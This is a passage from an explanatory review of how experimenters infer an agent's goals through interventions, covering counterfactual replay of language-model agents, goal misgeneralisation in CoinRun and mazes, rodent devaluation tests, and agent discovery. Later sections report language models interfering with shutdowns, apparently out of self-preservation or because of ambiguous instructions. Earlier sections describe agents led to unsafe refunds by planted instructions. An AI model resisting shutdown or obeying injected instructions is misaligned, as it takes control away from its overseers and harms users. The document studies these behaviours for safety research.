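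The answer then takes two steps. Seeing the agent take a red pill raises the probability that it is a red-lover from 0.5 to 0.996. A red-lover also takes the red pill behind the other gate with probability 0.996, while a green-lover does so with probability 0.004. The answer is therefore

$$0.996 \times 0.996 + 0.004 \times 0.004 = 0.992$$

Almost all of this confidence comes from the reference population. Suppose the population also contained agents that take red on the left and green on the right, and that these were as common as red-lovers. Both kinds would have behaved identically in the recorded round, so the record couldn't tell them apart, and the answer would fall to about 0.5. Déletang and colleagues accept this, and hold that we can't make meaningful counterfactual claims about such an agent without a suitable reference class. It may be hard to choose one for a newly trained system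 that resembles no earlier system.

### Automated interrogation

In all of these games, a person chose the variables and the intervention. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents an algorithm that chooses its own experiments. It builds a model in the style of STRIPS, a planning language that describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects. For a delivery robot, loading a package might require the truck and the package to be in the same place, and the effect would be that the package is in the truck.

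The algorithm connects the agent to a simulator and uses only one kind of query, the plan outcome query. Each query specifies a starting state and a list of actions. The agent tries to carry out the actions, and the reply gives the number of steps that succeeded and the resulting state. For example, a query might start with a truck and a package at the same location and have the agent load the package, drive to another location and unload it.

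Even a tiny problem has too many possible models to check one by one. A fact can appear in an action's preconditions as true, as false, or not at all, and likewise in its effects, which gives nine combinations. Two are redundant, since an action doesn't need to bring about something it already requires. That leaves seven options for each pair of fact and action, so five facts and two actions allow $7^{10}$ models, or more than 280 million.

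Verma and colleagues avoid this by starting with nearly empty models and adding one detail at a time, such as whether the truck must be present before loading. Each detail has three versions, in which the truck must be there, must not be there, or doesn't matter. The algorithm finds a plan for which two versions predict different outcomes, has the agent execute it, and discards a version that predicted the wrong outcome. This also rules out every more detailed model that contains the discarded version. In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021), the algorithm needed an average of 17 queries for a problem with five facts and three actions, which has nearly five trillion possible models by the same count. The largest problem tested, with 100 facts and ten actions, took 535 queries.

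They also prove that the learned model is sound, meaning that every causal relationship in it holds in the agent's true model, and complete, meaning that it leaves none out. Models learned from observation lack this guarantee. If a robot has only driven from locations painted blue, an algorithm that watches it may conclude that it can't drive from anywhere else, which is the same mistake as confusing the floor color with the pill.

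The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The agent's abilities must not change during the questioning, the reply must describe the state fully, and an action must always have the same result in the same state. The true model's preconditions must be simple lists of facts, and the model must be expressible in the user's vocabulary, so the user still has to think of the right variables. For example, if the robot can't lift heavy packages and the user has supplied no word for weight, the algorithm can't write down a correct model.

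Another limitation matters more for finding goals. Because the algorithm dictates the agent's actions, it learns what the agent can do and what happens as a result, but not what the agent would choose. A perfect interrogation of the agent that followed the floor in the T-maze would establish that it can walk to either arm, which is equally true of the agent that followed the pill.

### Re-running language-model agents

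An agent built on a language model reads instructions, writes out its next action, reads the result, and continues. The action is often a call to a tool, such as a search engine or a payment system. After a failure, the agent's developers have a complete transcript and want to know which step caused the failure. They commonly have a person or another language model read the transcript and identify that step. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best such method identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

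Transcripts can also mislead when the labels are accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, analysed thousands of runs in which attackers had planted harmful instructions. In 84.9% of the runs that ended in unsafe actions, the instruction had arrived in a reply from an online service. The benchmark's designers had put it there in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the high percentage isn't evidence that agents are especially likely to follow instructions in such replies. After adjustment for the type of attack and behavior, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear difference.

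Shah's software instead changes a step and lets the agent continue. It can resample an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history that the agent sees, or swap in a different model from that point on. Swapping the model replaces the agent, so it isn't a change to the environment. Because the model samples its text at random, the software repeats the continuation many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs.

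Suppose a customer-service agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. In one run, it looks up the order, decides to refund, and then issues the refund. In this situation it decides to refund 30% of the time, and the other two steps are routine. If we redraw the third step, the refund still happens. If we redraw the second, the refund rate falls from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the first step also lowers the rate to 30%, because every later step is redrawn too, including the decision, so the look-up seems exactly as important as the decision.

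To deal with this, Shah blames the latest step whose redrawing has an effect clearly different from zero, which he calls the point of commitment. In the example, this rule correctly picks the second step, the decision. But the result depends on the number of runs. If the agent had a 1% chance of backing out at the third step, a few dozen runs would miss it and the rule would still pick the second step, while many thousands would detect it and the rule would pick the third.

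Redrawing a step also measures how much the decision varies between draws, which is different from what it depended on. If the hidden instruction made the agent issue a refund 99% of the time, redrawing the decision would change almost nothing, even though the instruction caused the refund. To find that cause, the experimenter has to remove the instruction from the message and run the agent again.

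Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested a simulated case in which the outcome is bad only if two separate steps both go wrong, and each does so with probability 0.3 when redrawn. Redrawing both would lower the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Measured one at a time, the steps have effects of 0.91 and 0.70, which add up to far more than the total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, averages each step's effect over the cases where the other step stays fixed and where it doesn't:

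$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\right] = 0.455$$

The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third one. This is a good check of the arithmetic, but Shah validated the method only on small artificial models whose causal structure he had chosen himself. We don't yet know how well it locates the causes of real agents' failures. The tools must also be simulated, because repeated runs with real ones could, for example, issue a refund a hundred times.

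### Editing the history, and whether the replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should test this by experiment. They propose freezing a run partway through, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting the run continue. The experimenter might correct an earlier mistake, insert a new one, attribute the same words to a different speaker, or replace the history with harmless text of equal length. The last change tests whether the agent is failing simply because its history is long.

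Changing only the apparent source of a text can have a large effect on how a model responds to it. In work by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, a model explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the identical text appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as the model's own thought.

Editing the history while freezing everything else has a drawback similar to the problem with the key and the door. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, the experimenter can remove the mistake from the transcript, but the file will still be missing. The experiment then measures the direct effect of what the agent reads, in a situation that could hardly arise naturally. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the experimenter has to go back to a point before the deletion.

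The method also assumes that the frozen run resumes exactly where it stopped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed script in place of the language model. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times into a process with the same seed as the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

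The copies differed from the original because the environment draws its random numbers from one long sequence, and the saved state didn't record how far along that sequence the run had got. Every copy restarted from the same wrong place. When the researchers saved the position too, all 24 states matched the original. The final score was the same in every version, so comparing only final results would not have revealed the problem. DeepMind's grid-world debugger avoids it by storing the current seed with every node.

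The language model can also add randomness, even with random sampling switched off, because companies that host models process many users' requests together and small numerical differences between batches can change the output. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, the text differed in all four comparisons, while a model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. They want every such study to report how often an unedited replay matches the original, and they found no earlier study that does. They have also designed an experiment with eight versions of the history to separate the effects of length, errors and apparent source, but have not run it.

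When exact replay isn't available, the experimenter can compare averages over many runs. This shows what usually happens after a change, but a developer may want to know what would have happened in one particular run. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) addresses this for an agent that configures a mobile-phone network. A language model can choose each word, or piece of a word, by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The experimenter can save these random numbers and reuse them with a different request. The network's random conditions are unknown, so the researchers infer them from the recorded run.

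In 100 test cases, this method predicted data speeds with an average error of 0.15. Rerunning the whole system on the more realistic version of the network with new random numbers gave an error of 0.28, and running it in the simplified simulator gave 0.33. So matching the randomness helped more than realism did. The researchers knew the correct answers because the "real" network was itself a simulation.

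Reusing the random numbers can give misleading results when the same word means something different in the new situation. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the random numbers makes option 2 more likely again, even though the agent's earlier choice was cautious. The paper proposes describing the choice by its meaning, here cautious or brave, and carrying that meaning over to the new scene.

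They tested this on online comments by changing the end of a prompt and letting a small Llama model continue the text. The main emotion changed in 5% of cases with their method and in 37% when they reused the random numbers. Part of this advantage is built in, because the method is designed to preserve the emotion, which is what the test measures. As in the gated rooms, the answer depends on a choice the analyst makes beforehand. Someone who described the encounter with the bear as "stayed where it was" instead of "was cautious" would make a different prediction about the lion.

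## Environments that separate a goal from its proxies

An agent that always heads for a feature may be pursuing it, following it to something else, or repeating a movement that was rewarded in training. To tell these apart, an experimenter first lists everything that coincided with the intended goal in training, because training gave the agent no reason to prefer the goal to anything that always came with it. The experimenter then builds environments in which pursuing the goal and pursuing each proxy lead to different actions. These environments should otherwise resemble the training ones, so that the agent still has the skills to reach whatever it is pursuing.

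Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. In training, the right-hand end always has cheese with a lit lamp beside it, and the agent always goes right. It may be seeking the cheese or the lamp, or it may have a habit of going right.

| Cheese | Lamp | Cheese-seeker goes | Lamp-seeker goes | Agent with the habit goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (as in training) | Right | Right | Right |
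| Left | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Left | Left | Left | Left | Right |

If the cheese is moved to the left end and the lamp stays on the right, an agent that goes left is seeking the cheese, but one that goes right could be following either the lamp or its habit. No single environment can separate all three agents, because there are only two ends and so two of the agents must go to the same one. Any two of the new environments together are enough to tell all three apart.

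Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define precisely when an environment can separate a goal from a proxy. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ when $R$ is the intended goal, with later rewards counting for less, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. The level cannot separate them if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the goal:

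$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the goal. This is a weak requirement for an experiment. If a mouse has two equally short routes to a corner and the cheese lies on one of them, the level is distinguishing, but a mouse heading for the corner may still pick up the cheese by accident. Levels in which every good route to the proxy misses the goal are better for experiments.

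### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known experiments on proxies, the agent stays skillful after the change, unlike the one that missed the northern pills. These experiments use CoinRun, a game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin brings a reward. The level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 steps.

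Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one that earned it reward. This happened even though the reward was specified correctly, because running to the right and seeking the coin had earned the same reward in every training level.

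The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. They counted failures of ability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures to pursue the intended goal, in which it missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

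An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a crude program that keeps moving or jumping to the right. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance. They suggest that the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and they observed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

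A fairer baseline would be an agent that survives equally well and differs only in ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues came closer to this by estimating how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. So the coin may have influenced them somewhat, though much less than the direction did.

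Armstrong and colleagues also present a remedy, a proprietary algorithm that compares images from the old and new levels and forms two hypotheses about what earned the reward. After a person picked the right hypothesis and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. They describe this in their subtitle as solving goal misgeneralisation, which seems overstated because a person had to choose the agent's goal and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

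"Running right" is only one possible description of what the original agents were doing. They might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right.

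The agent's network has a second output, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come and guides training. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

### Telling a wrong goal from no goal

To say that an agent has the wrong goal, we have to show that it has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$. According to one explanation, an agent was pursuing some reward function $R$. According to the other, a "device" was following some fixed rule $d$ that links what it sees to what it does. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

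$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. If $p_{\text{dev}}$ is larger, the policy has more likely lost its abilities.

They tested this on artificial paths in an empty grid of 20 by 20 squares. Some paths led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and the goal-directed explanation was millions of times more probable for these. Other paths wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route, and the probability of an agent was only 0.07 for these. The definition therefore gives sensible results on paths built to be clear examples. In a large game, there are too many goals and rules to sum over, and it is hard to say how plausible each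 goal was beforehand.

### How much variation removes a proxy

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went for coins placed anywhere in the test. A little variation was not enough in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and then enlarged the region where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

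Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare variation may fail. Suppose each level's total reward lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce such an agent. For example, if one level in a hundred has the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always runs to the corner may lose only 0.01 on average. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and the CoinRun agents did well when just 2% of levels were distinguishing.

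One proposal is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, the difference between what the best policy for that level would earn and what the agent earns. If the agent goes to the corner instead of the cheese, regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the agent trains on more of those levels. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum provably also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward on any mix of the available levels. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but sometimes still produced agents that pursued the proxy.

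A search for high regret could also help an experimenter who only wants to test a finished agent and can't think of the right proxy. But regret is also high in levels that are too hard for the agent, so the experimenter would have to check the agent's behavior in each level the search finds. The method also needs a correct reward in these unusual levels and a simulator that can produce them.

### Color, shape and training history

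Some proxies are features of the goal object itself. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way. This suggests, but does not establish, that such agents follow color more than shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and ran them for more than 10 million episodes. They conclude that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular color channel. A yellow object is bright in both the red and green channels, while a red object is bright only in the red channel, so an agent that looks for brightness in the green channel would go to the yellow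 gem without having any general preference for color. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change which object the agent preferred.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than color. They trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects. The 276 pairs included colors and shapes that no agent had seen in training, and each agent played 100 episodes per pair.

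With this many choices, they could check whether an agent's preferences were consistent. They gave each object a score $s$ and assumed that the agent picks object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the scores of three objects are 2, 1 and 0, the agent should pick the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88%. No set of scores fits an agent with circular preferences, which picks $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents in this analysis had only seen one object at a time. This consistency is better evidence for something like a goal than a single choice between a gem and a line.

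They also trained 96 agents on one object and then on another. The first object's features kept some of their value after the second stage, even if they played no part in that stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature less, than it otherwise would have.

A simple model reproduces all of this. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object raises its value to some target $V$. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, the increase is divided equally among the object's features. If an agent starts from zero and trains on a red cross, red and cross each get $V/2$. If it then trains on a red ring, the red ring already has a value of $V/2$ because it is red, so red and ring each gain $V/4$.

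| Feature | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $V/2$ | $3V/4$ |
| Cross | $V/2$ | $V/2$ |
| Ring | 0 | $V/4$ |

The red ring is now worth $V$, but the red cross is worth $5V/4$. This version predicts that the agent would still choose the red cross over the red ring it has just trained on, because nothing in the second stage taught it to stop valuing crosses.

In the full model, some features can count for more than others, and the agent can confuse one feature with another. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than did the alternatives Brown and Young tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less overall than in this example. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and the seed made a large difference in Ramanauskas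 and Şimşek's color-and-shape experiments. The broad patterns across many agents are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one agent. The main lesson for experimenters is that the list of possible proxies should cover every stage of training, including stages with a different goal.

### Outcome devaluation

Offering an agent two objects shows which one it heads for, but not whether it does so only because of what the object leads to. Langosco and colleagues built a maze in which the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and used up one key per chest. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key could earn a reward. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest.

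Psychologists had faced a similar question about rats. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or out of habit, because the sight of the lever triggers a movement that past rewards have strengthened. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated the two with a method now called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made them ill after they ate the pellets away from the lever. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less.

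During this final test, the lever produced no pellets. If it had, even a rat that pressed purely out of habit could have learned to stop after getting a pellet that now disgusted it. The experiment also had to rule out the possibility that illness merely made the rats sluggish. The rats had been receiving a second kind of food that didn't depend on pressing, and when Adams and Dickinson made that food repulsive instead, pressing fell less. So the rats seem to have linked the lever to a particular food and taken into account how much they now wanted it.

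A year later, Adams found that rats with much more training kept pressing after the devaluation. An action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit. Devaluation also tends to reduce pressing more in rats that earned food in proportion to how often they pressed than in rats whose food depended mainly on how much time had passed.

If the action becomes less frequent, this is strong evidence against a pure habit, but habit is only one explanation if it continues. Later work by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine suggests that animals often have to experience a food in their new state before its changed value affects what they do to get it. An animal that keeps pressing might therefore be goal-directed but not yet know that the food has become worse.

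### Contingency degradation

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as attractive as before but makes it arrive whether or not the animal acts. We can measure how much an action $A$ matters for an outcome $O$ by the difference it makes:

$$\Delta P = P(O \mid do(A)) - P(O \mid do(\text{not } A))$$

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 10% of the seconds in which it presses the lever and in none of the others, so $\Delta P$ is 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering a pellet in 10% of the seconds without a press as well. Food follows a press as often as before, but $\Delta P$ is now 0. The rat should keep pressing if its brain strengthens any movement that food tends to follow, but should press less if it is sensitive to how much pressing raises the chance of food.

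However, pressing could also fall because free food makes an animal less hungry and takes time to eat. A good control is to give the animal a different free food in the same amounts, which has the same side effects but leaves the lever as the only source of the original food.

Free food can reduce how often an animal performs an action without making the animal forget it. *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement* (1980) describes pigeons whose pecking fell when food arrived regardless of what they did. When the food stopped, each pigeon started pecking again at nearly 200 pecks a minute, and the rate dropped again only in later sessions.

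The devaluation and contingency degradation tests complement each other. A rat could pass the devaluation test because it associates the lever with a food it now dislikes, even if it doesn't know whether pressing produces the food. Contingency degradation directly tests whether it knows this. But a rat that stops pressing when food also comes without pressing may be sensitive to the difference its action makes without having linked the lever to one particular food. Devaluation can show whether it has made that link.

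### Local changes for agents with a world model

Devaluation is awkward to apply to an artificial agent with a frozen policy, because the agent can't find out that an outcome has lost its value unless the change is visible, like the surplus of keys. The experimenter has to let the agent keep learning without letting it practise the new behavior, as the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test does. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced LoCA in 2020, drawing on experiments with rodents and people, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it.

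The environment has two end points, T1 and T2. T1 lies inside a small zone that the agent can enter but not leave.

| | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where the agent starts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 4 | 2 | Anywhere |
| Phase 2 | 1 | 2 | Only inside the zone around T1 |

In phase 1, the agent learns to go to T1 from almost everywhere. In phase 2, it discovers that T1 is now worth only 1, but it can't leave the zone, so it never practises going to T2. From time to time, the researchers pause all learning and start the agent in places across the environment. An agent that can combine what it just learned about T1 with what it already knew about the rest of the environment should go to T2 from most of these places.

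Wan and colleagues first compared three small agents that each learned a world model of a grid. All three did equally well in phase 1, but only one adapted in phase 2. It repeatedly updated its estimates for squares chosen from the whole grid, so what it learned about T1 could spread to squares outside the zone. The second agent updated only the square it was standing on, which in phase 2 was always inside the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions outside the zone were still based on how it had behaved in phase 1.

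Another agent, which had no world model, earned more in phase 2 than the two agents that failed. It was still going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1, while the other two mostly wandered back and forth and got nothing. Recording where each agent went, and not only its reward, keeps us from mistaking this for better adaptation.

The researchers then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn neural-network world models from images. The task was to move a two-part arm to one of two targets. Both agents did well in phase 1, but neither adapted in phase 2. This is surprising for agents that learn how their environment works, so the researchers examined the rewards that DreamerV2's world model predicted. Like many agents, DreamerV2 trains on a large store of past experience. This store still contained many records of the old reward at T1, and the model kept overestimating the reward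 there. When the researchers emptied the store between the phases, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

A year later, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presented a fairly simple remedy. When the agent stores a new experience and already has enough from similar situations, it deletes the oldest of those. Old records of T1 soon disappear, while records from the rest of the environment remain. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 came close to the best possible performance in phase 2. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) continued this work with harder versions of the test.

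The remedy has so far worked on small tasks. The arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, exploring is easy, and only the reward changes. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect that longer tasks may also require better planning, and that their way of judging which situations are similar would need updating if the effects of actions changed too.

An agent can fail a devaluation test even if it has a world model. DreamerV2 had one by design and still behaved as if T1 were worth as much as before, because of how it stored old experience. Anyone who saw only its behavior could have mistaken it for an agent with no world model. Passing the test is much stronger evidence that an agent has one, because an agent that never practised going to T2 has to use what it learned earlier to get there.

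### Editing instructions and stakes

An experimenter can tell a language model in its instructions that an outcome or a priority has changed, without retraining it. The experimenter can therefore test rival motives by editing a few sentences and leaving everything else unchanged.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some language models interfered with shutdowns that would stop them from finishing a set of maths problems. One explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, running each version of the environment 1,000 times.

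| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions add that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| As above, and the model learns that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

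OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each. The measure counts any action other than immediate compliance as a failure. In many of the runs outside the 7%, the model tried to save or hand in its work first, so these failures aren't all evidence of resistance.

The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than a strong motive for self-preservation does. If that motive were the main cause, clearer instructions shouldn't have removed the problem, and the threat of replacement should have brought it back. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and they note that the model often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

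The version with higher stakes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers raised the stakes only after making the instructions completely clear, when compliance was already at 100%. A weak motive for self-preservation could have been present in both versions but overridden by the explicit instruction. Raising the stakes in the version with 84% compliance would have been more informative, since compliance could more easily have fallen there. The final version, with the shutdown after the task, is more convincing. It uses the original instructions, which have no special rule to put the shutdown first, and a model with a strong motive to preserve itself should resist even when its work is done.

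A commenter on the study objected that a model might reason that staying on would help it achieve its goals, yet still obey an explicit instruction because it gives more weight to following instructions. One reply distinguished two versions of this idea. In the narrow version, the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general version, training has made the model seek to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The results fit the narrow version, and the reply held that they provide no real evidence for the general one. The commenter answered that the narrow reasoning is already the worrying kind, because shutdown would interfere with almost any task. They largely agreed about what the model did in this experiment but disagreed about what it suggests for other situations.

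*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Behavior varied greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow a shutdown was. The models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their general rules, than when it was in the user's message.

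Palisade also tried clearer instructions in its follow-up work, but they didn't completely remove the resistance. When Google DeepMind's researchers tested Palisade's wording in their own environment, it was less effective than their own wording. Instructions that a person might consider equivalent can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same model's motives. An experimenter should test several wordings of each version, as one would train a maze agent with several random seeds. They should trust a difference between motives only if it is larger than the differences between wordings.

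## Detecting agents by changing what their actions do

Contingency degradation shows whether a rat is sensitive to what pressing a lever achieves. The same idea can define an agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would probably charge something else if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

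Both the firm and the rock get good results in the world as it is, so we can't tell from their results alone which is an agent. The definition concerns what they would do if the world were different, which an experimenter can find out by changing it. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure for this and prove that, under certain assumptions, it identifies the agents in a system and their objectives. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has since adopted the definition, and calls this kind of agency functional because it concerns what a system does rather than whether it has experiences.

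### Rules as variables

In the main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. $D$ is the mouse's choice, $X$ is the square where it ends up, and $U$ is the result, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The choice influences the position, which influences the result.

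These three are object-level variables, which take a value in each round. Kenton and colleagues pair each one with a mechanism variable, the rule that determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. $\tilde X$ is how slippery the floor is, described by $p$. $\tilde U$ is where the cheese tends to be, described by $q$. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy. A graph that contains both kinds of variable is called a mechanised causal graph.

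Causal models usually treat such rules as independent of one another. The law that relates altitude to air temperature, for example, is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. But an agent may choose its policy in light of the other rules. A mechanised graph therefore allows arrows between mechanism variables, and an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ means that changing the ice changes the mouse's policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with grass that needs less water, he might water it less, so the rule for how the grass responds to water has an arrow to his watering policy.

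### Changes before and after the policy is set

The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can find out about the change. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed the framework of mechanised games that the mouse example relies on. The paper distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from those made afterwards.

Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, the mouse can learn this and change its policy. This is a pre-policy intervention on the mechanism variable $\tilde U$. The experimenter can instead wait until the mouse has finished learning, then push it into the left-hand square in a single round. This is a post-policy intervention on $X$. The mouse could not take the push into account when it settled on its policy, so its unchanged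 policy is no evidence against its being an agent.

Most of the maze experiments in earlier sections were post-policy. Moving the pill in front of a frozen agent shows which rule it has learned, while the agency test is about how that rule would change if the agent could learn about the move. The LoCA test is closer to the agency test, because the agent keeps learning after the reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1.

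When there are several agents, some may know about a change and others may not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to this case, so each agent decides based on the interventions visible to it. For example, an experimenter could tell a buyer, but not the seller, about a new tax.

It isn't always obvious which parts of a physical system are object-level variables and which are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors, commented on a forum summary of the work, also titled *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), objecting that we have to make this division before we can apply the test. That requires knowing what counts as the system's policy and what inside the system represents its influence on the world. Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify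 agents than to show how to identify them.

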